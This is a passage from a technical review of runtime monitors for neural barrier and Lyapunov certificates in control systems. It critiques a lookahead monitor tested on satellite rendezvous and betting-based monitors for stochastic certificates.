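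The bound can fail without this remainder. Suppose a car accelerates steadily at 1 metre per second squared, and a monitor with l = 1 observes it every 0.1 seconds and predicts its position 2 seconds ahead. The explicit terms of the bound add up to 2.05 metres, but the actual error is 2.10 metres, so a ball of radius 2.05 metres around the predicted position would not contain the car's actual position.

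TPM also missed violations in its own tests. On simulated model racing cars steered by controllers that head for the widest gap, with a horizon of half a second, it failed to warn at 711 of the 99,034 time steps that called for a warning. With a horizon of one second it missed 298, but it also raised false alarms at 23% of all time steps. For a simulated F-16 fighter jet, with a horizon of about 1.65 seconds, it missed none in 33.75 million steps. These results are good for a predictor and beat the standard time-to-collision measure in most of the comparisons, but even a test with no misses doesn't show that a monitor is sound, which requires a reason why it cannot miss a violation.

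Such a reason requires an assumption about the dynamics. In *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Systems*, Djeumou, Vinod and colleagues (2020) assume known upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of f and g, and known bounds on the inputs and measurement noise. Their algorithm, DaTaReach, then needs only one recorded run of states, rates of change and inputs. Each recorded point narrows down the rate of change at that state, and the Lipschitz bounds limit how much the rate can differ at other states. DaTaReach combines these to find the range of possible rates at every state, and from that computes where the system can go.

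A simplified version for the running example shows how far this reaches. Suppose that the monitor knows nothing about F except that it has Lipschitz constant 1, which is true for |x| ≤ 0.81. It observes x = 0.5 and measures the rate −0.375 exactly. At any other state x the rate then differs from −0.375 by at most |x − 0.5|. Following the two extremes shows that after time t the state lies between

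0.5 − 0.375(eᵗ − 1) and 0.5 − 0.375(1 − e⁻ᵗ).

After 0.1 seconds this interval is very narrow, running from 0.461 to 0.464. After 1.5 seconds its lower end has fallen below −0.8, and soon the Lipschitz constant is no longer valid. The actual run approaches zero throughout.

The same uncertainty affects the verifier, because the Lie derivative contains F. If the verifier has to allow for every possible rate, it can prove the derivative condition for B(x) = 0.64 − x² only down to x ≈ −0.25, which the region reaches after 1.1 seconds. With observations every 0.1 seconds, the horizon can then be at most 0.9 seconds. Checks that cover 2.2 seconds succeed only once the run is within about 0.06 of the target.

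For each time step, DaTaReach computes one set that contains the state at the end of the step and another, the "a priori rough enclosure", that contains the state throughout the step. A monitor has to verify the second set. Djeumou and colleagues give a formula for the enclosure that works if the step is short enough relative to the Lipschitz bounds. In the example, a step of 0.1 seconds from x = 0.5 gives an enclosure from 0.458 to 0.542.

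Many other data-driven methods compute reachable sets only at discrete time steps. *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (Naderi, Hegazy and Alanwar, 2025) updates such sets from live measurements with bounded noise, which suits a monitor well. *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (2026) handles reachable sets with more complicated shapes, also in discrete time. Using either method for a system that moves continuously requires a bound on the system's speed, so that the sets can be widened to cover the motion between steps.

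Some bound on the dynamics therefore has to come from outside the data, for example from physics or the design of the motors. Djeumou and colleagues note that the Lipschitz bounds can be estimated from data, but that the guarantees are then weaker. A run also contains no information about the effect of inputs that the controller never used. If the input was zero throughout, the recording does not determine g.

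Replacing the assumption with a probabilistic guarantee leaves some chance of error. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) computes regions that hold with probability 1 − α, where α is the accepted chance of error. If each region separately contains the run with probability 99.9%, a monitor that makes ten checks per second makes 600 in a minute, and the chance that at least one region misses the run could be as high as 60%. A guarantee for the whole run avoids this accumulation but is still probabilistic. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further weakness in regions estimated from simulated runs. Even if an estimate misses only a tiny share of the possible end states, those states may lie far outside it.

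### The verifier only has to be right when it accepts

Henzinger and colleagues assume a verifier that accepts a region if and only if the conditions hold there. Offline verifiers often fall short of this because they run out of time or report near misses. But the proof above uses only one direction, that acceptance implies the conditions hold, so a sound but incomplete verifier is enough if the monitor treats every inconclusive answer as a rejection. This causes false alarms when the conditions do hold but the verifier can't confirm it.

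Even a complete verifier would cause some false alarms, because the region it checks contains states that the run will not visit. More arise because the monitor is supposed to work without access to the controller, even though the closed-loop dynamics depend on it. The verifier can work around this by proving the derivative condition for every input that the controller might choose, which is more than the certificate requires.

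A single false alarm ends the monitoring in the published algorithm, because the algorithm never withdraws an alarm. At ten checks per second, a verifier that wrongly rejects one region in 6,000 would end the monitoring about every ten minutes. The theorem does not require alarms to be permanent. Suppose that the verifier accepts the region computed at 5.0 seconds, rejects the next few, and accepts the one computed at 5.6. The first region covers the run until 7.2 seconds and the last one covers it from 5.6 to 7.8, so there is no gap. The monitor could withdraw its alarm at 5.6 seconds and still be sound, as long as the original controller has remained in control.

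### Late results

Every check must finish within the time limit, so a low average running time is not enough. A verifier's running time is hard to predict, because a region that crosses many activation regions, or one where the condition holds by a narrow margin, can take far longer to check than the one before it.

If the monitor keeps its old verdict until a new one arrives, its horizon shrinks by the length of the delay. With the figures above, a result that arrives half a second late leaves the monitor relying on a region that reaches only 1.5 seconds ahead, and no alarm signals this. A hard limit of 0.1 seconds fixes the problem by counting any unfinished check as a rejection. A slow verifier then causes false alarms but no missed violations.

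Henzinger and colleagues suggest running several checks in parallel if each takes longer than ε. If a check takes at most c seconds, its region has to cover a period of h + ε + c seconds. For c = 0.35, that is 2.45 seconds instead of 2.2, and four checks run at once. Adding processors helps only up to a point, because a longer period requires a larger region, which takes longer to verify and so lengthens the period again.

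### The first two seconds

The published algorithm starts with the verdict "no violation" before it has checked anything, but the proof assumes that the first time interval of length ε + h has already been verified. Without that verification, the absence of an alarm during the first 0.1 seconds is not based on any check, and a violation during the first 2 seconds could come with less warning than the theorem guarantees.

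This gap is easy to close if the system is stationary before it starts. The monitor can verify the region for the first 2.1 seconds before the system moves, however long that takes, or someone can verify the region for all initial states offline. The gap is harder to close if the monitor restarts mid-flight, since the drone cannot wait for the result. The monitor should then report that it has no verdict yet, and its guarantee begins with the first completed check.

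### From the certificate's conditions to safety

The theorem guarantees that the certificate's conditions hold on the run until t + h. Safety until then also requires B to be positive at the start and α to be locally Lipschitz.

The first section's argument for α(s) = s also works for any locally Lipschitz α, because some constant K then satisfies α(s) ≤ Ks for every s between zero and the largest value of B on the run. The value b(t) of B along the run is therefore at least b(0)e^(−Kt), so it stays positive. The verifier has also shown that B is negative at every unsafe state in the regions, so the run visits none of them.

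The first section used dx/dt = 1 and B(x) = −x² to show what goes wrong if b(0) = 0. Checking a region instead of a run does not help in this example, because the derivative condition applies only at x = 0 and the verifier accepts any region. The monitor should therefore evaluate B once at the start and require a positive value.

The requirement on α is easier to overlook, because Henzinger and colleagues ask only for a class K function. Consider a system with two state variables,

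dx/dt = 1, dy/dt = −3x²,

with B(x, y) = y and α(s) = 3s^(2/3). This α belongs to class K but is not locally Lipschitz at zero. Let the run start at (−1, 1), where B = 1. After time t it has reached x = t − 1 and y = (1 − t)³. The Lie derivative of B is −3(1 − t)², and until t = 1 the value of α(B) is exactly 3(1 − t)². Their sum is zero, so the derivative condition holds at every moment up to t = 1. At t = 1 the run arrives at B = 0, and then it leaves the set. From there on B is negative and the condition no longer applies, so the run never violates it.

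The same α appeared in the first section, in Konda and colleagues' example B(x) = x³, where the gradient of B is zero on the boundary. Here the gradient is never zero, so the steepness of α at zero is enough to cause the failure.

Checking the region around the run detects the problem. For y ≥ 0, the condition holds only where y ≥ |x|³, and the run follows the edge of that set until it reaches the origin. At the neighbouring state (−1, 0.9), the left-hand side is about −0.2, so the verifier rejects any region that includes it. More generally, if the region includes all states near the run and the gradient of B does not vanish where B = 0, Nagumo's argument applies locally and rules out the crossing. But the theorem does not require the region to include neighbouring states. A perfect abstraction function would return only the run itself, the verifier would accept it, and the system would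 leave the set where B ≥ 0 without an alarm. If α(s) = s instead, the left-hand side at the start is −3 + 1 = −2, and the monitor raises an alarm at once.

### No finite horizon proves convergence

The framework also accepts Lyapunov functions, but the result is weaker. Ames and colleagues class asymptotic stability as a liveness property, meaning that something good must eventually happen. A monitor that looks 2 seconds ahead can establish that V decreases over the next 2 seconds, but however often it repeats the check, it can't establish what happens beyond the latest 2-second window.

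Even an infinite run without violations may not converge to the target. With the constant-error controller from the section on offline proof, V(x) = x² decreases forever on a run from x = 0.5, but the run settles near x = 0.02 instead of zero. A lookahead region would eventually include states between 0 and 0.02, where V increases. The verifier would then reject the region unless it excluded a ball around the target containing those states.

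A monitor can still prove progress over a finite time. In the original running example, if the verifier confirms the earlier decay rate κ = 0.72 throughout the region, V falls below 24% of its present value within 2 seconds. The system will therefore be within 0.05 of the target after 2 seconds if it is within 0.10 now.

### What the checks cost

The argument for verifying at runtime is that it needs far fewer grid points. Offline, a d-dimensional unit cube needs about (L/c)^d points. Henzinger and colleagues point out that covering a run of length 1 takes only L/c points, and that number grows in proportion to the run's length. For L/c = 100 and six dimensions, a run of length 1 needs 100 points instead of 10¹².

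This would be enough if the run were known in advance. Because it isn't, the monitor has to verify the region, which usually extends in all d dimensions. Verifying a box with sides of length s takes about (sL/c)^d points. At a million evaluations per second, the monitor can check 100,000 points in 0.1 seconds. In six dimensions, that is fewer than seven points along each side, so the box can be at most about 0.07 wide. If each variable's rate of change is known only to within ±v, the box is 4.4v wide after 2.2 seconds, so v can be at most about 0.015.

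| What the grid covers (L/c = 100, six dimensions) | Points |
|---|---|
| A run of length 1 | 100 |
| A box of width 0.07 | about 118,000 |
| A box of width 0.14 | about 7.5 million |
| The whole cube | 10¹² |

The exponent d remains, but it applies to a smaller base. Doubling the width of the box multiplies the work by 64, and the width can grow exponentially with the horizon. Liu and colleagues prove a related result for estimating reachable sets from sampled runs. Locating every state that a system can reach after time T to within a distance r takes on the order of (e^(LT)/r)^n samples, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and n is the number of state variables. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method based on independent samples can do better in the worst case. With L = 1 and six variables, extending the horizon from one second to two multiplies the number of samples by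 about 400.

Linear bounds and activation regions do better than a grid, both offline and at runtime, but they also need more computation as the region grows. The lookahead monitor's advantage is clearest when the horizon is short and the dynamics are well known, because the regions are then small. The monitor can also work with a certificate that is false in states the system never reaches, even though such a certificate can't be proved offline over the whole state space.

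A monitor must also keep repeating its checks while the system runs. At its full budget of a million evaluations per second, it does as much work in twelve days as the offline proof would have taken. A fleet of 1,000 drones does that much work in 17 minutes, although one offline proof would have covered them all. If a checked region ever grows to contain the whole set B ≥ 0, a successful check proves the derivative condition everywhere it applies. Together with the initial-set condition, this amounts to the offline proof, so monitoring is no longer needed.

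## A lookahead monitor tested on satellite rendezvous

Henzinger and colleagues tested their lookahead monitor on a simulated satellite, the chaser, which must stay within a safe region while approaching another satellite, the target, in orbit. The six state variables are the chaser's position and velocity relative to the target. The controller sets the thrust along three axes every 0.1 seconds. The certificates are ReLU barrier functions, so the monitor can search the boundary B = 0 one linear region at a time, much as SEEV does offline, but it checks only states the chaser could soon reach.

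The model is linear, which makes each check cheap. Close to a target on a circular orbit, the relative position (p, q, r) approximately follows the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations:

d²p/dt² = 3n²p + 2n·dq/dt + u₁

d²q/dt² = −2n·dp/dt + u₂

d²r/dt² = −n²r + u₃

Here n is the target's angular speed in radians per second, and u is the thrust per unit mass. Because these equations are linear, a linear program is enough to check how B changes on an activation region.

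### From the cone to the boundary

After each observation, the monitor goes through these steps:

1. Start from the observed state and add, one time step after another, the states that the permitted thrust could produce. Henzinger and colleagues call the growing set a cone. Stop as soon as it contains an unsafe state. If it contains none by the end of the horizon, raise no alarm.
2. Repeatedly halve the line between the observed state and the unsafe state, until a midpoint lies in an activation region that contains a state with B = 0.
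3. Verify the barrier conditions in that region, and raise an alarm if they fail.
4. Flip one neuron at a time to find the neighbouring regions. Verify those that meet the cone, then move on to their neighbours. Put those that lie outside the cone on a waiting list.
5. Grow the cone by one time step and go back to the waiting list. Stop when the list is empty or the horizon is reached.

The running example dx/dt = −x + x³ shows the steps at work. Its unsafe states are those with |x| ≥ 0.9. Write the certificate 0.8 − |x| as

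B(x) = ReLU(x + 2) − 1.2 − 2·ReLU(x),

which is the same function for |x| ≤ 2. (The earlier formula, 0.8 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), won't do here, because two neurons switch at x = 0 and the monitor flips only one at a time.) The system never moves faster than 0.385 while |x| ≤ 1, so let the cone grow by 0.04 at both ends in each step of 0.1 seconds.

From x = 0.5, the cone after nine steps runs from 0.14 to 0.86. A monitor with a nine-step horizon stops there and raises no alarm, without evaluating B. With a longer horizon, the cone reaches the unsafe state 0.9 at the tenth step. The first midpoint, 0.7, lies in the region x ≥ 0, which contains the boundary state 0.8. B rises there at the rate 0.288, so the region passes. The monitor puts the neighbouring region, x ≤ 0, on the waiting list because the cone reaches down only to 0.1 and so does not enter it.

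Step 2 relies on B being negative at the unsafe state. If B is positive there, the line may not cross the boundary, leaving no crossing for the search to find. The published pseudocode doesn't check this. An implementation should evaluate B at the unsafe state first and raise an alarm if the value isn't negative, since that alone violates the unsafe-set condition.

### Alarms and running times

Henzinger and colleagues trained four certificates of different sizes and first ran SEEV on each. SEEV verified the network with two layers of eight neurons in 50.21 seconds and the one with four layers of eight in 253.20 seconds. It had not finished checking the network with eight layers of sixteen after two hours. It found the largest network, with sixteen layers of sixteen, unsafe in only 6.03 seconds, because one counterexample is enough to show that a network is unsafe. Size alone doesn't determine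 these times, since Zhang and colleagues verified their own satellite networks of the two smallest sizes in only 9.8 and 60.1 seconds.

The monitor then observed 323 runs from random initial states, with horizons of up to 200 steps (20 seconds). The table shows how many runs had each outcome and, in brackets, the average time per monitoring step in milliseconds.

| Network | Outcome | 40 steps | 80 steps | 120 steps | 160 steps | 200 steps |
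|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 | no alarm | 323 (2.52) | 323 (2.85) | 323 (3.27) | 323 (3.82) | 323 (4.06) |
| 4 layers of 8 | no alarm | 323 (2.72) | 323 (3.64) | 323 (4.90) | 323 (6.69) | 323 (8.21) |
| 8 layers of 16 | no alarm | 318 (2.76) | 292 (3.01) | 255 (3.35) | 199 (3.75) | 142 (4.01) |
| 8 layers of 16 | alarm | 5 (6.18) | 26 (5.09) | 63 (5.18) | 113 (8.64) | 164 (7.84) |
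| 16 layers of 16 | no alarm | 318 (3.09) | 292 (3.33) | 255 (3.70) | 199 (4.07) | 142 (4.39) |
| 16 layers of 16 | alarm | 5 (6.49) | 31 (5.70) | 68 (6.47) | 124 (10.37) | 181 (8.93) |

The two certificates that SEEV had proved never caused an alarm. On the other two, the number of runs with alarms rose with the horizon, from 5 at 40 steps to 164 and 181 at 200 steps. The average overhead stayed below 16 milliseconds per step, within the control interval of 100 milliseconds.

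The counts for the network with eight layers of sixteen neurons sum to 323 at 40 steps, but to 318, 318, 312 and 306 at the longer horizons, so up to 17 runs are missing. Henzinger and colleagues don't explain the difference. If a check crashed or failed to finish in those runs, the omission matters, because a sound monitor has to count an unfinished check as an alarm.

Henzinger and colleagues read the growing number of alarms as evidence that a longer horizon detects more violations. They do not report how many of the 323 runs entered the unsafe set, so we can't tell from the table how many alarms were false or how much warning they gave. A longer horizon also produces more alarms because the cone is larger. If we ignore the orbital terms, the range of positions the thrust can reach grows with the square of the time, so it is 25 times as wide after 20 seconds as after 4.

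Monitoring the network with four layers of eight neurons takes 8.21 milliseconds per step. Assuming similar hardware, 51 minutes of monitoring takes as much computing time as SEEV's proof. A monitor makes more sense for the network that SEEV couldn't settle in two hours.

### Silence without a look at the certificate

The two larger networks had the same number of runs without an alarm at each of the five horizons: 318, 292, 255, 199 and 142. Two certificates with different weights, one twice as deep as the other, are unlikely to pass in the same number of runs at every horizon, but the cone doesn't depend on the certificate. Most likely, both networks were tested on the same 323 runs, and the monitor raised no alarm exactly when the cone contained no unsafe state. If so, the monitor never checked either certificate in the runs without an alarm.

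The running times fit this explanation. At 200 steps, a silent run took 4.39 milliseconds per step with the 256-neuron network, about half as long as with the 32-neuron network. That would be odd if the monitor had been verifying regions of the larger network.

If this inference is right, the silent runs on the larger networks are ordinary reachability results, showing that the chaser could not reach the unsafe set within the horizon, whatever the values of B. This is a good reason to call a run safe for that long, but it is not evidence for the certificate. Henzinger and colleagues take the silence at short horizons as a sign that even an incorrect certificate can be enough on part of the state space. That may well be true, but these runs don't support it if the monitor never used the certificate.

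With the largest network, every run in which the cone met the unsafe set ended in an alarm. A monitor without a certificate, which raises an alarm whenever the cone contains an unsafe state, would have produced the same 181 alarms at 200 steps. The certificates made a difference only on the two small networks, where the cone presumably met the unsafe set in the same 181 runs and the boundary check prevented an alarm in all of them. But SEEV had already proved those two certificates. The monitor would be most interesting for a certificate that no one can prove offline but that passes locally where reachability alone would raise an alarm. The table contains no clear case of this.

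The implementation also falls short of the soundness theorem because it takes B into account only after the cone meets the unsafe set. Under the theorem, if the monitor raises no alarm, the certificate's conditions hold on the run up to the horizon. Take the run from x = 1.01 with the false certificate 1.44 − x², where the derivative condition fails after 0.90 seconds and the run becomes unsafe after 1.52. If the monitor predicts the run exactly for the next 0.5 seconds, the theorem requires an alarm by 0.40 seconds. The implementation raises none until about 1.02 seconds, when the unsafe state comes within its horizon and the condition has already failed. The alarm still comes half a second before the run becomes unsafe, so the implementation can guarantee safety up to the horizon, but not that the certificate is valid along the run.

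### Every permitted input, or only one

Henzinger and colleagues state conditions for a ReLU certificate that include the control input π(x). Their monitor has access only to the thrust limits, and the paper does not say what replaces π(x) in the check. The check could require the conditions to hold for every permitted input, or for at least one.

A chaser that moves along a single line shows the difference. Without the orbital terms, dp/dt = v and dv/dt = u, where p is the distance to the target, |u| ≤ 1 and |v| ≤ 0.9. A collision means p ≤ 0. Let B = p + v − 1, which is at most −0.1 in a collision and changes at the rate v + u. At the boundary state p = 1.5, v = −0.5, full thrust away from the target raises B at the rate 0.5, and full thrust towards it lowers B at the rate 1.5. The state therefore passes a check that requires only one suitable input but fails a check that requires every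 input to be suitable. A controller that coasts from there, with u = 0, leaves the set B ≥ 0 at once and hits the target three seconds later.

SEEV looks for only one suitable input, which is enough for Zhang and colleagues because their controller uses the certificate to choose its inputs. If a monitor of an unknown controller uses the same check and raises no alarm, that shows only that safe inputs exist on the part of the boundary it examined.

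Requiring the condition for every permitted input would justify a guarantee about an unknown controller, but it would also make the certificate nearly redundant. If some permitted thrust could take the chaser from a state with B > 0 into the unsafe set within the horizon, B would have to fall through zero on the way. The condition would then fail for that thrust at or near the crossing, so a thorough check of all inputs would fail too. Such a check can pass only when the unsafe states in the cone are unreachable and were included because the cone is an overapproximation. The certificate could then correct a loose cone, but it could not do more than an exact reachability computation.

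The results suggest, though only indirectly, that the monitor used the weaker check, accepting a region when one input was suitable. If the cone met the unsafe set in 181 runs at 200 steps, both small networks passed the boundary check in all 181. If the check had covered every permitted input, they could have passed only if the chaser could not actually have reached the unsafe set in any of those runs, despite having 20 seconds to steer towards it. That seems less likely. The weaker check would fit SEEV's verdict on the same two networks, but it would not support the theorem, whose conditions concern the closed-loop system with its actual controller.

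What an alarm proves depends on the same choice. If no permitted input satisfies the condition on one of the flat pieces of the boundary, the certificate is invalid. The monitor would then have settled during a run what SEEV could not settle in two hours for the network with eight layers of sixteen neurons. If the monitor requires every permitted input to satisfy the condition, an alarm shows only that at least one input fails, and the controller might never choose that input. Alarms at the corners are harder to interpret. The monitor's conditions come from the 2023 work on exact verification, and Ren and colleagues point out that a valid certificate can fail that work's test because the solver has to use a stricter version of the exact condition.

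### Parts of the boundary that the search can miss

The search begins at a single boundary region, so it can miss a disconnected piece of the boundary, as the offline section showed. Some of these omissions are harmless. Ren and colleagues note that only one connected component of the set B ≥ 0 has to satisfy the conditions, provided it contains the initial states. Missing the boundary of another component therefore doesn't matter for a run that would first have to cross the boundary of its own component to reach it.

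At runtime the problem can arise even if the whole boundary is connected. For example, a drone may be in the middle of a long corridor that is closed at one end. The boundary of the certified set runs along one wall, around the dead end and back along the other wall, so it is connected. The cone may touch both walls without reaching the dead end. If the monitor starts at the left wall and examines only boundary regions that meet the cone, it never checks the right wall, even though the drone could hit it.

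The pseudocode is ambiguous on whether this happens. It omits the linear program that SEEV uses to confirm that a neighbouring region contains a state with B = 0. If the pseudocode is taken literally, the monitor would also pass through regions away from the boundary, where there is nothing to check, and could cross the corridor to the other wall. This closes the gap if the cone is convex and neurons switch one at a time, but the monitor then visits many more regions. The paper's prose, however, describes a search over boundary regions only.

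The waiting list can also make the monitor miss a violation. After each step, the monitor discards every region on the list that the cone still doesn't meet. In the running example, the region x ≤ 0 joined the list when the cone reached down to 0.1. One step later the cone reaches down to 0.06, so the monitor discards the region. The list is then empty, and the search ends after 11 steps even if the horizon is 40. With 40 steps, the cone would have included the other boundary state, x = −0.8, from step 33 onwards. No violation occurs at that state, but the monitor would have missed one if it did. Keeping each region on the list until the cone meets it or the horizon ends would fix this. The implementation may already do so, since the pseudocode is only a sketch of it.

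### Between steps, and against the clock

Henzinger and colleagues compute the cone by "fixed-step unrolling with known input bounds". The theorem requires the cone to cover the motion between steps, which this method doesn't automatically do. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the benchmark, states within 0.25 of the target are unsafe. A chaser with a relative speed of 1 covers 0.1 between two steps, so it could enter the unsafe ball to a depth of about 0.005 and leave again while both computed states are outside it.

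That is a small error, and widening each slice of the cone by slightly more than 0.05 in position removes it at this speed. Longer intervals between samples need more widening. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Robust and Non-greedy Control Barrier Functions* (2026), which studies spacecraft operating close to each other, notes that margins for the motion between samples can shrink the set of admissible states considerably when updates are far apart. Computing these margins often requires a demanding optimisation at each time step. This is easier for a linear model, because its Lipschitz constants are the same everywhere.

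The reported times are averages, so they don't show that every check met the theorem's deadline. If one check in twenty missed the deadline by taking 150 milliseconds and the others took 1 millisecond, the average would be about 8.5 milliseconds, close to several entries in the table. The pseudocode also passes the horizon h to the cone without the two extra intervals that the theorem requires, so a horizon of 200 steps supports a guarantee for at most 198.

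The averages would be higher on a spacecraft. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes space-grade processors as typically outdated and less capable than current equipment. On a processor ten times slower than the experiment's, the slowest entry in the table would become 104 milliseconds, which is longer than the control interval.

### Near the boundary and beyond linear models

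Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge some limits. When the system operates close to the boundary of the certified set, the cone meets many boundary regions, and verifying them all may take too long for real-time use. Checks are therefore likely to be slowest when a delay is most harmful. If the system is already about to leave the certified set, a fail-safe mechanism may not react in time even to a prompt alarm. They also acknowledge that the monitor in their case study uses the system model to make predictions, so only the controller is treated as a black box. If the real dynamics differ from the model, the chaser may leave the cone.

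The paper presents the monitor as a complement to offline verification and suggests also using it during testing to collect counterexamples for retraining. False alarms do little harm in testing, and if the monitor misses a region, the result is one fewer training example rather than a lost satellite.

The paper argues that the framework also applies to nonlinear systems, given a suitable verifier and a suitable way to compute the cone. Both are harder without linearity, because each region needs a nonlinear solver such as dReal instead of a linear program, and the cone needs bounds on the nonlinear terms that tend to widen with the horizon. The tests on one linearised system with four networks support the claim that local checks can take milliseconds on average when the model is linear and the certificate has at most 256 neurons. They give no basis for estimating the times on nonlinear systems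 such as a freely rotating drone.

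## Monitoring certificates of stochastic systems

In the systems discussed so far, the same state and input always lead to the same next state. With random disturbances, such as gusts of wind or slipping wheels, the next state can vary, and a certificate can only restrict what happens on average. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) and *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* each describe a monitor for certificates of this kind.

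### What a single step shows

One of the test systems in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* has a single state variable and moves in discrete steps:

xₖ₊₁ = cₖ·xₖ(1 − xₖ²).

At each step, c is drawn uniformly from [−1, 2]. Runs start with |x| ≤ 0.4, and states with |x| ≥ 1 are unsafe. The certificate is B(x) = x². Since the average of c² is 1, the expected value of B after the next step is x²(1 − x²)², so B falls on average at every safe state except zero.

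B often rises on individual steps even when its expected value falls. From x = 0.4, B rises in about 27% of cases, and with c = 2 it rises from 0.16 to 0.45. A monitor that tests the condition on every step, as CertPM does, would soon raise an alarm even though the certificate is valid. A step on which B falls does not confirm the condition either, because B also falls on many steps when its expected value is rising. The monitor observes only one outcome from each state the system visits, while the condition concerns the average over all possible outcomes from that state.

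### Stochastic barrier functions

A stochastic barrier function meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
2. B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state.
3. From every safe state x, the expected value of B after the next step is at most B(x).

In the earlier sections, a run was safe as long as B stayed at or above zero. Here the sign convention is reversed, so low values of B are safe and a rising B is a warning.

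The conditions give a lower bound on the probability that a run stays safe. Freeze the run at the first unsafe state it reaches, so that B stays at 1 or more from then on. Let p be the probability that the run has become unsafe by step k. The expected value of B at step k is at least p, because B is at least 1 on the unsafe runs and never negative on the others. But the expected value can't have risen since the start, so it is at most B(x₀). Hence p ≤ B(x₀). This holds for every k, so the run stays safe forever with probability at least

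1 − B(x₀).

In the example above, the bound gives a probability of at least 84% that a run from x = 0.4 is safe. The true probability is 100%, because |x(1 − x²)| is at most 0.385 for safe states, so the next state never exceeds 0.77 in absolute value. The bound is correct but can be very loose.

Some systems can't have a useful certificate of this form. If every step adds Gaussian noise, a run will eventually leave any bounded safe set, so its probability of staying safe forever is zero. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) therefore lets the expected value of B rise by up to β per step and bounds the probability of safety over only the first H steps. If B is at most γ on the initial states, the same argument shows that this probability is at least 1 − (γ + βH). With γ = 0.05 and β = 0.0001, the bound is 85% for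 1,000 steps and falls to zero at 9,500.

Proving the third condition offline for a neural network takes an extra step, because the expected value of a network's output has no simple formula. Mathiesen and colleagues split both the states and the possible disturbances into cells and use linear bounds on each combination. On a model of a moving vehicle, they certified a safety probability of 87% with a network of three hidden layers, while sum-of-squares optimisation gave 0% or failed. Splitting the disturbances can also show that a certificate is invalid. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* divides the noise of a two-dimensional system into 400 equally likely cells and bounds the network on each. At one state, the certificate's expected next value is at least 0.1328 and its present value is at most 0.1266, so the certificate is invalid.

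That calculation requires the dynamics and the distribution of the noise. A monitor in the field has neither, only a sequence of observed values.

### Testing by betting

The approach in both papers is to treat the certificate's condition as a claim that a betting game does not favour the player, and then to play the game. If the player wins a large amount, the claim is probably false.

Giacobbe and colleagues first compute a score W for each step. They take the change in the certificate's value, subtract the change that the condition allows on average, and divide by a bound on the largest possible loss. The score is never below −1, and its expected value is at most zero as long as the condition holds.

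The monitor's wealth M starts at 1. Before each observation, the monitor chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1 using only past observations. After the observation, it multiplies M by 1 + λW, where W is the score. Since the expected score is at most zero, the expected wealth after the step is no greater than the current wealth. M is therefore a supermartingale for any such choice of stakes.

Ville's inequality, which goes back to a 1939 book by Jean Ville, says how unlikely it is that such a quantity ever becomes large. For any δ between 0 and 1,

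P(M reaches 1/δ at any time) ≤ δ.

The proof is the same as the one for the safety probability. If we freeze the wealth M when it first reaches 1/δ, its expected value is at least 1/δ times the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ. That expected value can't exceed the starting value of 1, so the probability is at most δ.

The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth M reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05. If the condition holds, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most 5%. An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level, repeated after each observation, does not have this guarantee and is practically certain to raise a false alarm eventually if the expected score is exactly zero.

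Giacobbe and colleagues also cover the case where the condition holds for a while and then fails. The probability that an alarm comes before the first violation is still at most δ. A certificate with several such conditions gets one monitor for each, with the 5% divided among them.

### A robot on a hill

Their running example is a robot that starts at a distance of 10 from its target and stops once the distance is at most 1. At each step, it moves 0.01 forwards with probability 3/4 or slips 0.01 backwards with probability 1/4. The certificate is the distance x. Its expected decrease of 0.005 at every step proves that the robot eventually stops with probability 1.

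Now suppose there is a hill between distances 7 and 3, steepest at 5, where the probability of slipping is 1/4 + a. The expected decrease is then too small everywhere on the hill. With the score

W = (change in x + 0.005)/0.02,

a forward step scores −0.25 and a slip scores 0.75. On flat ground the average is 3/4·(−0.25) + 1/4·0.75 = 0, and at the steepest point it is a.

With a fixed stake of 0.5, each slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and each forward step multiplies it by 0.875. On flat ground the expected factor is exactly 1, but the typical run loses about 2% per step, and rare runs with unusually many slips offset this loss in the average. If a = 0.25, half the steps at the steepest point are slips, and the wealth typically grows by almost 10% per step. Starting from 1, it would reach 20 after about 32 steps there.

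But the robot takes about 600 steps to reach the hill. By then, a monitor with this fixed stake would typically have less than a hundred-thousandth of its wealth left, so it would need about 165 steps at the steepest point instead of 32.

Giacobbe and colleagues have two remedies. The monitor adjusts its stake, for example to the one that would have earned the most on past scores, and stakes nothing when those scores suggest no violation. It also keeps part of its initial wealth in reserve and uses it to open new accounts. In some of their experiments, an account opens every 256 observations, and the first gets 1/2 of the initial wealth, the second 1/6, the third 1/12 and so on. An account that opens after 8,192 observations starts with 1/1,122, so it has to grow by a factor of 22,440 instead of 20 to trigger an alarm alone. Because growth is exponential, this takes only about 3.3 times as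 long.

An alarm on the hill would be correct, since the certificate's condition fails there. But the robot still reaches its target with probability 1 for every a below 3/4, although it takes longer.

The score also depends on what is known about the system. The divisor 0.02 is valid because a step never covers more than 0.01. Without this bound, the monitor can still use the fact that x is never negative and so can't fall by more than its present value. Giacobbe and colleagues describe this choice, combined with an allowed change of zero instead of −0.005, as valid but less informative. The monitor then tests only whether x rises on average. When a ≤ 0.25, x never rises on average, so the scores give no evidence of the violation, however long the monitor observes.

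### How many observations it takes

Suppose that the expected score is at least ε at every observation and that no score exceeds 1. Let ρ be the wealth in an account that uses the constant stake ε/2. Giacobbe and colleagues prove that the monitor raises an alarm with probability at least 1 − γ within

(8/ε²)·ln(1/(δργ))

observations. For ε = 0.1, δ = γ = 0.05 and the full starting capital ρ = 1, this is 800·ln 400, or about 4,800.

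The number of observations needed depends most on ε, which is squared in the denominator. A violation a tenth as large, with ε = 0.01, needs a hundred times as many observations, about 480,000. Capital matters much less, since an account with a hundredth of the wealth needs about 8,500 observations instead of 4,800.

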